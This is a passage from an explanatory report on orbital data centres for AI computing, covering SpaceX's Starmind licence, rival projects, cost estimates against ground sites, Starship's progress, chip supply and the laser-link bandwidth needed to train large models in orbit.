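# Orbital data centres and the competition for AI computing power between companies and states

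## What orbital data centres are and who plans to build them

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of satellites working together, whose main purpose is to run computing work for users. Most current plans concern artificial intelligence (AI). Satellites have carried computers for decades, but mostly to steer the spacecraft or process data from its own instruments. An orbital data centre would offer its processing capacity, or compute, to users on the ground much as an ordinary data centre does, but it would use solar panels instead of a grid connection and radiators instead of cooling towers.

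Companies in the United States and state-backed groups in China announced orbital data centre projects in 2025 and 2026. The largest would put a million satellites in orbit. AI developers need very large amounts of compute to build and run their models, and governments increasingly treat it as a strategic resource. A big new supply above every state's territory could therefore shift the balance among companies and among states. As of December 2026 the supply is tiny, and the main American projects have one test satellite in orbit between them.

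### Power, cooling and communication

Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, and clouds never block it. But a satellite in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the surface, circles the planet in roughly one and a half to two hours and can spend about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. Most of the companies therefore prefer a dawn-dusk orbit, which passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night. A satellite there crosses the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening local time (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*), and its panels face the Sun almost without a break.

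Nearly all the electricity that a computer draws turns into heat. A satellite can shed this heat only by radiating it, since a vacuum has no air or liquid to carry it away. Smith is right that an orbital data centre needs no cooling water, but the cold of space, which Smith gives as the reason, helps less than one might expect. A surface radiates power P = εσAT⁴, where A is its area, T its absolute temperature, σ a physical constant and ε a number between 0 and 1 for how well the material radiates. With ε at 0.9, a panel at 27 °C radiates about 410 watts per square metre from each side. A satellite drawing 100 kilowatts would therefore need a two-sided panel of about 120 square metres, and more once the designer allows for the heat that the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. It would also need about 250 square metres of solar cells, if the cells turn 30 per cent of the sunlight into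 electricity. A radiator at 77 °C sheds nearly twice as much heat as one at 27 °C, because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so engineers have a strong reason to let the chips run hot.

These areas are why the planned satellites are so big. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their size as 70 to 75 metres.

SpaceX intends to rely on laser links between satellites for communication, according to *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses commercial radio use. The lasers would carry data within the new constellation and to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet network. Starlink satellites would then send the data to ground stations.

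Inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer requests, is an easier job for a fleet of satellites than training a large model. One user's question seldom has anything to do with another's, so separate satellites can handle them, and a typed question and its answer take up very little of a laser link's capacity. Training a large model across many satellites would need far more from the links. In training, which produces the model, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, exchange their results, adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and repeat the process many thousands of times. A slow link anywhere holds up all of them.

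### Why the idea took hold in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have run short of electricity on the ground, and often of grid connections. A developer can put up a building and fill it with chips faster than a utility can add power lines, substations and generating plants, so large new customers have to queue. Catenaa's *FCC reviews SpaceX plan for orbital AI data centers* puts the consumption of AI data centres in the United States at 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, equivalent to a constant draw of about 21 gigawatts. The figure probably covers all data centres, not only those used for AI.

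Local opposition to data centres has also grown. Residents object to higher electricity bills, noise, and the water and land the sites use, and some local governments have paused new permits. Chips in orbit need no land, grid connection or county board approval. According to Catenaa, SpaceX told the FCC that orbital computing could grow without further strain on local power and water.

The claim that orbital data centres escape regulation is more doubtful than the claim about power. Satellites need radio licences, rockets need launch licences, and people living near launch sites and ground stations may object to them. Moving to orbit replaces many local authorities with a few national ones, which may be quicker but makes each project depend on fewer decisions. The prospect of much cheaper launches, above all on Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, also made the idea look practical, though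 whether launches will become cheap enough remains uncertain.

### The American projects

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has the largest plan. On 30 January 2026 it asked the FCC for permission to operate a system of up to one million satellites, which it now calls Starmind. That is almost 24 times the planned size of Starlink, which Smith puts at 42,000 satellites. In the application, SpaceX described the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", a hypothetical society that uses all of its star's energy output.

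Shortly after filing, SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company (Riley, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*). The purchase gave SpaceX a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models. SpaceX then included orbital data centres in its pitch to investors before its record stock market flotation in June. It has not yet launched its first-generation satellite, AI1, which Musk says could reach orbit as early as the third quarter of 2027.

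The computer for AI1 comes from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin NVL72 system designed with SpaceX. The NVL72 is a rack, a cabinet of chips that work as a single machine. According to *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026), Kyber Galaxy keeps the rack's 72 graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the AI work, and its 36 general-purpose processors. It is about a third of the size and weight of the rack on the ground, and weighs roughly half a tonne. Its electronics tolerate radiation and can recover when a cosmic ray flips a bit. Engineers removed the cables and chose materials that release little gas in a vacuum (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia may also supply the computer for other companies' spacecraft, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

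Kyber Galaxy makes the plan more concrete, since SpaceX no longer has to assume that somebody will build a suitable computer. If each satellite carried one Kyber Galaxy, SpaceX would need about 1,400 satellites to put 100,000 GPUs in orbit, and the largest AI sites on the ground already hold more GPUs than that. The computer alone weighs half a tonne, without the solar arrays, the radiator or the rest of the spacecraft.

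Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied to the FCC in March 2026 for Project Sunrise, a network of up to 51,600 data centre satellites. Like SpaceX, Blue Origin has its own rockets. In the same month Amazon, which Bezos founded and which is building a rival to Starlink, asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application.

Starcloud, a start-up, has a much smaller budget and is the only one of these companies with a data centre satellite in orbit. It launched Starcloud-1 in November 2025 with a single Nvidia H100, a GPU then common in data centres on the ground. The company used it to train NanoGPT, a very small language model, and to run Gemma, a model Google had already trained. The test showed that a standard AI chip can work in orbit, but it could not test links between chips because the satellite carried only one. Starcloud plans 88,000 satellites. Riley reports that the company raised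 $250 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $2.3 billion.

In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, which it calls a research project. The company plans to begin with two prototype satellites, which it is building with the satellite operator Planet and hopes to launch by early 2027. The prototypes would carry Google's own AI chips. Google's engineers propose to fly later satellites in tight formation so that short laser links can join them into one large computer.

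The Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies that plan to build orbital data centres, five of them American. Smith notes that the FCC has so far approved only SpaceX's application.

### The FCC order of 25 November 2026

The FCC's Space Bureau gave the approval under delegated authority, meaning that its staff decided without a vote of the commissioners. The order, DA 26-1273, is 14 pages long (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*). The bureau granted one part of the application and deferred another. It authorised up to one million satellites in six shells, or altitude bands, between 500 and 1,002 km, whereas SpaceX had asked for altitudes up to 2,000 km.

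The licence, the main American approval for a million orbital data centres, covers only a backup radio. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), the radio would let operators on the ground track a satellite, check its condition and send it commands if the laser links to Starlink fail. SpaceX must avoid interfering with other authorised users of those frequencies and must accept interference from them. Ordinary traffic would travel by laser, which is outside the radio spectrum that the FCC assigns. The bureau did not assess whether the satellites would make money, compute efficiently or stay cool, according to Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026).

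The most important condition is that SpaceX must apply to modify the licence and submit a final debris plan before it deploys anything in the four shells that begin at 686 km or higher. For the other two, which lie below 600 km, the bureau accepted SpaceX's plan for getting rid of dead satellites. The altitude matters because thin air at 500 km slows a dead satellite enough to bring it down within years, while one at 1,000 km can stay up for centuries. The FCC normally requires operators in low orbit to bring a satellite down within five years of the end of its mission. SpaceX wanted the option of moving some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun, but the bureau deferred that request for lack of information.

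This condition applies to most of the constellation. Industry analyst Canales (2026) points out in *Starmind* that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites above 600 km. One million satellites is therefore a maximum, and SpaceX cannot come near it without a further decision from the FCC.

SpaceX had also asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines, but the bureau set its own schedule. SpaceX must have one satellite working in its assigned orbit by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. According to Riley, missing any of the deadlines would void the licence.

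The licence requires SpaceX to build very little at first and a great deal later. SpaceX could keep the licence until November 2035, nine years after the order, with a single working satellite. If it did only that minimum, it would then have to add about 137 satellites a day for two years to meet the next deadline, and 365 a day for the three years after that. Starting earlier would lower those rates, but even a steady build-up from late 2027 would mean adding more than 30 satellites a day until 2035. SpaceX also did not have to post a surety bond, money that an operator forfeits if it fails to build what it has licensed. Holding the licence costs the company little, so the licence is weak evidence of how much SpaceX will build.

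Canales expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. SpaceX says it aims to add 100 gigawatts of orbital compute a year. By Catenaa's figure, that is nearly five times the average power draw of American data centres in 2024. SpaceX wrote in its stock market filing that this "will require thousands of launches per year". By Canales's count, US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, and Starship has reached orbit twice. Canales discloses having worked for Viasat, a satellite operator that opposed the application. The launch figures do not depend on that history, but they reflect permits in 2026, and SpaceX has years to seek more.

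Viasat, Amazon's satellite business and the American Astronomical Society each petitioned the FCC to deny the application. Riley quotes Amazon as calling the project "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". SpaceX answered on 16 March 2026 in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). The bureau rejected all three petitions. It found that no FCC rule limits the number of satellites in a constellation, and that the astronomers' concern about infrared brightness is outside the scope of a radio licence.

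The bureau also declined to require an environmental review. It relied on an October 2026 FCC decision that treats licensed operations in space as activity outside US territory, and so outside the agency's duties under the National Environmental Policy Act. The Federal Aviation Administration still has to assess the effects of rocket launches. The astronomers replied that the FCC should consider the brightness of satellites because no other licensing agency can. Their argument is strong, since the FCC could otherwise approve the constellation without any US licensing body weighing its effect on the night sky. The effects also extend beyond the United States. Boucher notes that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones.

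### Capacity as of December 2026

SpaceX will have to report to the FCC twice a year how many Starmind satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered the atmosphere and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach. None of the satellites has been launched yet. The table lists satellite numbers because the companies have published few comparable figures for computing power. China has a single row, and its best-known project is the Three-Body Computing Constellation from the research institute Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space.

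| Project | Announced or requested | Licensed as a constellation | Launched | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | Up to 1,000,000; first AI1 planned for 2027 | Up to 1,000,000; final debris plan still due for the four shells above 600 km | None | None |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | Up to 51,600 | None | None | None |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | None | 1 test satellite, November 2025 | 1 chip, which has trained a very small model and run a finished one |
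| Project Suncatcher (Google) | 2 prototypes by early 2027; no fixed size for a later fleet | None | None reported | None |
| China (summary) | Several projects; Three-Body alone plans about 2,800 | Outside the FCC's licensing | First 12 Three-Body satellites, May 2025 | Early tests of AI processing in orbit |

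## When computing in orbit would become cheaper than on the ground

An AI company pays for the same chips on the ground or in orbit, so moving to orbit can save money only on other costs, such as power, cooling, structure and repair. For one gigawatt (GW) of computing over five years, published estimates of these other costs range from $4.7 billion to $135.6 billion in orbit, compared with about $11 billion to $17 billion on the ground. The low orbital estimates assume that Starship becomes fully reusable and that satellites become much cheaper to build. As of December 2026, SpaceX has made real progress on the rocket, but nobody has built satellites of this kind at the price those estimates assume.

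### What one gigawatt costs

A one-gigawatt AI data centre on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run, van Berkel reports in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Construction includes $12 billion to $20 billion for computing hardware, $14 billion to $18 billion for electrical equipment, $7 billion to $12 billion for land and buildings, and $5 billion to $10 billion for cooling. Electricity costs only about $0.6 billion a year, so free sunlight would save $3 billion over five years, a fraction of the cost of the electrical equipment. But a building on the ground lasts 20 years and can house four generations of chips, while a satellite's solar panels and radiators are lost with it after about five years.

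The most detailed comparison is *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) by Forethought, a non-profit that studies the consequences of advanced AI. It first compares the cost of supplying one kilowatt continuously for five years in orbit and on the ground. Solar panels like those on Starlink satellites would cost $1,198 before launch and weigh 17.6 kg. A ground site with solar panels, batteries and a back-up gas turbine would cost $5,590, or $4,392 more. Launching the panels would cost that much at about $250 per kilogram, so at that price power would cost the same in orbit as on the ground. If the ground site had no gas turbine and needed enough batteries for several days of bad weather, the break-even launch price would be about $1,090 per kilogram.

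These thresholds favour orbit because Forethought counts the full price of the ground equipment against five years of use. If the equipment lasted 20 years and only a quarter of its price were counted against each five-year period, the $250 threshold would fall to roughly $20. Forethought also compares orbital solar power with the usual lifetime costs of ground power stations, and finds that it would be cheaper than all of them at a launch price of around $50 per kilogram. It estimates today's launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram.

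For the full data centre, Forethought spreads the cost of ground infrastructure over 20 years and the cost of satellites over five. It assumes that chips and related hardware cost $25.6 billion per gigawatt everywhere. The last column of the table excludes that amount.

| Forethought's scenario for 1 GW | Five-year cost ($ billion) | Without chips ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
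| Ground, own solar panels with gas back-up | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Ground, own solar panels with batteries only | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg, equipment 17% lighter than on the ground | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg, equipment 54% lighter | 30.3 | 4.7 |

Forethought concludes that computing in orbit could match the cost of computing on the ground if launch prices fell to about $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of today's price. Orbit would then save $1.8 billion against the cheapest ground site, or 5 per cent of the total, but a modest overrun in the price of the satellites would cancel that saving.

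### Why another estimate is so much higher

*Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), by NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, reaches a very different result. It estimates that providing one gigawatt for five years would cost $135.6 billion in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground, excluding chips. NSDPI used a public cost model by the engineer Andrew McCalip and took most of the satellite's properties from the Starlink V2 mini, which SpaceX already mass-produces. It assumed that launch costs $1,600 per kilogram and that the satellite costs $22 per watt, yields 37 watts per kilogram and spends 60 per cent of each orbit in sunlight.

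Launch accounts for more than half of the total cost. NSDPI found that the total would drop to $58.9 billion if launch cost $1 per kilogram, which implies that the satellites weigh about 48,000 tonnes. It describes $1,600 per kilogram as the expected price for a fully reusable Starship. That price is hard to accept because Forethought gives nearly the same figure for launches today and expects full reuse to bring it below $100.

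The next table replaces NSDPI's inputs one after another with more favourable ones. The results between the first and last rows are approximate and assume that costs, apart from $1 billion for development, rise in proportion to the number of satellites.

| Input changed (earlier changes stay in place) | Five-year cost without chips ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| None: NSDPI's estimate for orbit | 135.6 |
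| Launch at $100/kg instead of $1,600 | about 64 |
| Sunlight for 95% of the orbit instead of 60% | about 41 |
| Satellite hardware at $10 per watt instead of $22 | about 21 |
| 100 watts per kilogram instead of 37 | about 19 |
| NSDPI's estimate for the ground | 16.6 |

Cheaper launch closes about 60 per cent of the gap. The sunlight figure is easy to correct because the companies plan to use dawn-dusk orbits, for which Forethought assumes a figure of 95 per cent. The lighter satellite would save about $48 billion at a launch price of $1,600 per kilogram, but weight makes little difference once launch is cheap.

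The price of the satellites is much harder to settle. Even with almost free launch, NSDPI's satellites cost three and a half times as much as its ground site. Forethought's $100 scenario leaves $9.4 billion for satellites, spares and launch together. Its launch forecasts imply about 41 kg of satellite per kilowatt, so launch would take roughly $4.1 billion, leaving about $5 per watt for the satellites and spares. That is less than a quarter of the price in McCalip's model, and it must also cover propulsion, guidance, pumps and laser links. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends about as much on cheap satellites as on Starship.

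Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion for chips to both of NSDPI's totals gives $161 billion in orbit and $42 billion on the ground. Orbit then costs about four times as much as the ground instead of eight, though the difference in dollars stays the same. NSDPI cites an estimate that computing hardware makes up less than 1 per cent of the cost of an orbital data centre, but it would make up 16 per cent of the $161 billion total and 73 per cent in Forethought's $100 scenario.

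Some of NSDPI's assumptions favour orbit. It assumes solar cells lose 2.5 per cent of their output a year, while Forethought assumes 8 per cent for the cheap silicon cells that Starlink uses. It also appears to charge the ground site's full construction cost, $12.5 billion, to five years. In NSDPI's most favourable case, orbit costs $15.4 billion, slightly less than the ground, but this requires launch at $30 per kilogram, which NSDPI calls ambitious even for 2040. McCalip is more optimistic about a company that owns both the rocket and the AI developer, telling Ars Technica that "it's really close", in an interview quoted in Six Colors' *Are orbital data centers economically viable?* (2026).

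According to *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), orbit can compete only if the price of building and launching a kilogram of satellite, multiplied by the satellite's mass per kilowatt of computing, is less than the cost of ground infrastructure per kilowatt. Communication and operating costs make the condition stricter. Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that the satellite's mass is between 34 and 59 kg per kilowatt. At 40 kg, and with ground infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, manufacture and launch together may cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The inputs to McCalip's model imply that manufacture alone costs $814 per kilogram, so under the $250 limit such satellites would be too expensive even if launch were free.

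SpaceX may face an even lower limit because it builds data centres so cheaply on the ground. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, an early draft of the filing put the cost of the company's first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. That figure cannot include the chips, which cost about ten times as much, and it may also exclude rented power equipment. Taken at face value, it means that launch and manufacture together would have to cost SpaceX less than about $68 per kilogram for computing in orbit to be cheaper.

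Van Berkel estimates a lower launch cost of $2 billion per gigawatt, at $200 per kilogram. This estimate relies on Elon Musk's claim that a tonne of satellite can supply 100 kilowatts of computing. With Turyshev's higher masses, launching a gigawatt at the same price per kilogram would cost $6.8 billion to $11.8 billion.

### Cooling

Calculations suggest that cooling an orbital data centre is a solvable problem, though critics often call it the fatal flaw, and that the cooling equipment would take up a good part of the satellite's mass. Forethought applies the radiation formula given earlier (the Stefan-Boltzmann law) to a flat white panel with an emissivity (ε) of 0.92 that radiates from both faces, then subtracts the heat the panel absorbs. At 20 °C, the two faces together emit 770 watts per square metre of panel. The panel absorbs 137 watts from the Sun and the Earth, which leaves a net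 633 watts. At 40 °C, the net figure rises to 866 watts.

The computer on SpaceX's AI1 satellite would draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at its peak, and the satellite's radiators would cover up to 110 square metres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*. A panel at 40 °C would need 139 square metres to shed 120 kilowatts. With 110 square metres, the radiators would have to run at about 56 °C under the average load and about 73 °C at the peak, if both faces radiate. Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C, because chips slow down at around 85 °C and run 15 to 25 degrees hotter than the coolant. The design therefore works for the average load but has little margin at the peak. Musk has said that GPUs can operate at 370 kelvin, or 97 °C, which would give SpaceX more margin.

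The International Space Station sheds about 70 kilowatts of heat from 422 square metres of radiator, at a cost of up to $500 million, according to Tom's Hardware. Its radiators run much colder than a data centre's would, and its designers had little commercial reason to save weight. Forethought estimates that the station's radiators shed 13 watts per kilogram, while thin carbon-fibre panels at 40 °C could shed about 360. At those rates, shedding 120 kilowatts would take about nine tonnes of the station's radiators or a third of a tonne of carbon-fibre panels. NASA has tested carbon-composite radiators on the ground, but nobody has flown panels this light at the size a data centre needs.

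If the lighter panels work, Forethought expects radiators to make up 2 to 4.5 per cent of the total cost. If engineers cannot improve on the station's design, the extra mass would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt even at $100 per kilogram. Orbital computing would still be possible, but it would cost $38.5 billion, more than a ground site with a grid connection or gas back-up.

### Chips that nobody can replace

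Chips in large AI clusters fail often. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. A technician can replace a broken part on the ground, but a chip that fails in orbit stays broken, and some of the capacity of the solar panels and radiators that served it goes unused.

Forethought assumes that 9 per cent of the chips fail each year. After five years 0.91⁵, or 62 per cent, would still work, so the satellite would have lost 38 per cent of its computing power. Forethought does not count replacement chips as an extra cost of orbit, since a ground operator would have to buy them too, but it adds 38 per cent to the cost of launch and of all the other hardware in orbit.

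The 38 per cent is a rough allowance. An operator that needed an average of one gigawatt over the five years would have to launch about 25 per cent extra at the start, while one that needed a full gigawatt on the last day would have to launch 60 per cent extra. The failure rate is also uncertain. If each of Meta's 419 failures had destroyed a GPU, the annual rate would have been about 17 per cent and the five-year loss about 61 per cent. Satellites avoid dust and humidity, but they must survive launch vibration and years of radiation.

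Radiation depends strongly on altitude. Google exposed its AI chips to a proton beam and saw the first memory faults at a dose of 2,000 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. At 550 km, behind 10 mm of aluminium, a chip would receive about 750 rad in five years. Between 800 and 1,000 km, it would receive 1,000 to 2,000 rad every year, so it could reach 2,000 rad within one or two years. SpaceX plans to fly AI1 at roughly 600 km, but its licence for Starmind extends to 1,002 km. Forethought estimates that a shield 20 mm thick would cost $200,000 to launch at $500 per kilogram. That is cheap next to $9 million worth of chips, but the shield would add 400 kg, about a fifth of AI1's weight.

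### Musk's 100 gigawatts a year

In October 2025 Musk argued that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, would add 100 GW of AI computing annually. At 150 tonnes per flight, Starship would have to fly about 6,700 times a year, or 18 times a day, carrying 15 megawatts each time. Fortune (2026), citing the company's filing, reports that SpaceX launched about 7,400 tonnes from 2023 to March 2026, more than 80 per cent of the mass that reached orbit worldwide. Musk's plan would require launching about 135 times that amount every year.

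The number of flights depends on how much computing fits into a tonne, and other estimates are less favourable than Musk's. The table assumes 150 tonnes per flight throughout.

| Basis | Satellite mass per kilowatt | Computing per flight | Flights for 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's claim | 10 kg | 15 MW | 6,700 |
| AI1, at the 70 kW per ton that SpaceX gives | 14 kg | 10.5 MW | 9,500 |
| Forethought's slow scenario | 41 kg | 3.7 MW | 27,000 |
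| NSDPI's inputs | 48 kg | 3.1 MW | 32,000 |
| Turyshev | 34–59 kg | 2.5–4.4 MW | 23,000–39,000 |

By Forethought's figures, 100 GW would take 75 flights a day, about four times as many as Musk's claim implies. SpaceX's specification for AI1 falls 30 per cent short of the claim. Even that specification would be hard to meet, because it allows 14 kg per kilowatt for the whole satellite, while Forethought calculates 17.6 kg for Starlink-like solar panels alone, allowing for five years of wear. SpaceX would need much lighter panels, or it may be quoting the satellite's power when new.

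Volume could also limit the load. For Starship's first orbital flight, SpaceX packed 26 Starlink V3 satellites, which weigh about two tonnes each by van Berkel's figures. The same number of AI1 satellites would carry about 3.1 megawatts of computing, close to Forethought's figure. SpaceX may well fit more satellites into an operational flight than into a test.

Even a successful programme would soon reach its maximum size. The full Starmind constellation of a million satellites would supply 120 GW, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026), so SpaceX would complete it in 14 months at Musk's rate. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would then have to replace 200,000 a year to keep the constellation at that size.

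### How far Starship has come

Starship consists of a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called Ship. Forethought assumes that the two together cost $90 million to build. If SpaceX threw both away after one flight, a launch would cost about $475 per kilogram. Reusing only the booster would reduce this to about $228. If each stage flew ten times, each flight would cost $9 million for construction and $5 million for operations, or $93 per kilogram with a load of 150 tonnes. With 25 flights each, the cost would be about $51 per kilogram. If a reusable Starship could carry only 100 tonnes, the cost with ten flights per stage would be $140 per kilogram, well above the level at which Forethought finds that computing in orbit would cost the same as on the ground. These are SpaceX's own costs, and it can charge other companies more.

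SpaceX has flown some boosters of its smaller Falcon 9 rocket more than 30 times, which shows that frequent booster reuse is possible, but it has never reused the rocket's upper stage. Starship's upper stage, Ship, returns from orbit and so re-enters the atmosphere much faster than a booster. Its heat shield has to survive more than 1,400 °C without expensive repairs between flights.

When Forethought published its study in May 2026, Starship had not reached orbit. It did so on 28 September, after 13 suborbital tests. One of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, and SpaceX at first announced that it would give up on reaching orbit (Foust, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, 2026). The controllers then changed their minds, and the upper stage released its Starlink satellites. It splashed down north of Hawaii after three hours (Spaceflight Now, *Starship returns to Earth*, 2026).

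On Flight 15, on 13 and 14 November, Ship spent 22.5 hours in space and then returned to Texas, where the launch tower's arms caught it for the first time. The booster had a low-fuel alarm and came down in the sea. SpaceX has caught boosters on three earlier flights and reflown two of them, but it has yet to show that it can refly either stage quickly, according to Wall's *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026). Flight 16 will not show this either, because it will use two new vehicles. SpaceX expects to fly it in December, though the date of 10 December has disappeared from official documents, and launches from Florida may have to wait until February, according to Lausson's *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant* (2026).

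The catch removes one major doubt about full reuse. But the cost estimates, including the forecast price of $100, depend on SpaceX flying the same Ship ten or more times with little work between flights, which it has not yet attempted.

### Two timelines

Forethought describes a slow and a fast scenario for orbital computing. In the slow one, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030. In 2031, SpaceX has 18 vehicles that each fly every six days, and their 1,095 flights put about 4 GW of computing into orbit. New capacity on the ground is forecast to reach about 100 GW by 2030, so orbit would add little by comparison until later in the 2030s.

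In the fast path, Starship begins to deploy Starlink V3 satellites in 2026 and achieves rapid reuse by 2027. SpaceX opens two more factories, owns at least 48 Starships by early 2028 and makes more than 10,000 flights in a year. Up to 100 GW would be operating in orbit by the end of 2030. Starship began deploying V3 satellites in September. Rapid reuse is much harder, and the fast path allows about a year for it.

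Forethought's forecast lies between the two. Forethought expects orbital data centres to become competitive in cost within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule. It expects them to supply no meaningful share of computing before 2030, but thinks they may host much of the new capacity built in the 2030s. This applies only if AI does not transform the economy first. Google's more cautious analysis suggests that launch prices may fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would make the cost of orbital data centres comparable to what ground sites pay for energy, according to The Next Web.

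Musk predicted in October 2025 that orbit would be the cheapest place to generate AI computing within two to three years, or by October 2028 at the latest. Since the first AI1 satellite will fly in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest, SpaceX would have little more than a year after that launch to meet his prediction. The company was more cautious in its stock market filing, where it warned that orbital AI computing and its other plans for industry in space "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US securities law requires companies to list such risks, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX expects to fail.

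Permits could limit launches even if Starship is reliable. Forethought calculates that the current limit of 145 Starship launches a year would allow about 0.5 GW of new orbital computing annually, and that regulators would have to raise the limit at least 35-fold for orbit to supply a substantial share of computing power.

### Chips could run short before rockets do

If Starship succeeds, the next limit may be the supply of chips. At Forethought's price of $25.6 billion per gigawatt, Musk's 100 GW a year would need about $2.6 trillion of computing hardware annually. Launching a million tonnes at $100 per kilogram would cost $100 billion, about 4% of that. With 72 GPUs on each 120-kilowatt satellite, SpaceX would need 60 million GPUs a year. Van Berkel notes that projected worldwide investment in AI data centres for 2030 is well below 100 GW a year, for training and inference alike.

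According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet*, SpaceX states in its filing that orbital AI at scale requires "significantly more" chips "than are currently available to us". SpaceX buys its GPUs order by order, without long-term contracts with its direct suppliers. It plans a chip factory called Terafab with Tesla, using Intel's manufacturing technology, but neither company is obliged to stay in the project.

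A chip shortage would weaken the case for orbit even if launch became very cheap, because every chip SpaceX put on a satellite would leave one fewer for data centres on the ground. Orbital data centres add to the world's computing power only if their chips would otherwise sit idle for lack of electricity or a building. The research firm SemiAnalysis similarly argues that computing in space makes sense once demand for AI far exceeds what ground sites can supply, provided that radiators, solar arrays and launch also become considerably cheaper.

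Ground sites have not reached that limit. Companies that cannot get a grid connection install their own gas turbines, and xAI opened its first site in Memphis in 122 days. SpaceX itself still aims to have 5 to 10 GW of data centre capacity on the ground by 2027, according to Griessel's *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (2026). Matching 5 GW in orbit would take more than 40,000 AI1 satellites.

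## Whether large AI models can be trained in orbit

A single satellite has trained a very small AI model, and a satellite like AI1 should be able to run a large one. Training a large model in orbit is much harder, because thousands of satellites would have to exchange data far faster than today's laser links allow. Google has proposed links about 100 times faster than those on Starlink satellites. Its engineers have so far reached about a twelfth of that speed, and only in a laboratory.

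### What the chips exchange at every step

Developers train a large model by copying it to many groups of chips and giving each group different data. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors. The groups then average their gradients, an operation called all-reduce, and apply the same change to every copy of the model. The next training step cannot begin until this exchange is complete, whereas inference does not require it.

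Van Berkel considers a model with one trillion parameters, trained on about a gigawatt of computing spread over either 8,000 racks on the ground or 8,000 satellites. At each training step, the machines have to exchange 12 bytes per parameter for gradients, weights and related numbers, or 12 terabytes (TB) in total. The table shows how long sending 12 TB once would take over different connections.

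| Connection | Speed | Time for one step | Time for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Starlink laser link | 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) | 16 minutes | 3 years |
| Google's laser link, as tested on the bench | 800 Gb/s | 2 minutes | 4.6 months |
| Google's laser link, as proposed | 10,000 Gb/s | 10 seconds | 11 days |
| One rack in a ground cluster, with 72 connections | 57,600 Gb/s | 1.7 seconds | 2 days |

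Training a frontier model takes several months and can require several hundred thousand steps, so the Starlink link is far too slow. The ratios between the rows are more reliable than the times. Developers on the ground divide each copy of the model among several racks, so that each rack sends only its share, and begin sending gradients while the chips are still calculating. They could do the same in orbit.

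A satellite would also have four to six laser links instead of one. Six links at the proposed speed would carry 7.5 TB per second, slightly more than the 7.2 TB per second of a ground rack. But they would connect the satellite to only six neighbours, while switches on the ground can connect a rack to any other.

### Satellites joined by lasers

Most companies plan to link separate satellites by laser. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, Project Suncatcher. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 Gb/s over thousands of kilometres. Data centres on the ground use much faster optical equipment, but its receivers need hundreds of microwatts of light. After 5,000 km, a laser beam has spread to a radius of at least 95 metres, and a telescope 10 cm wide collects only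 about 1.6 microwatts.

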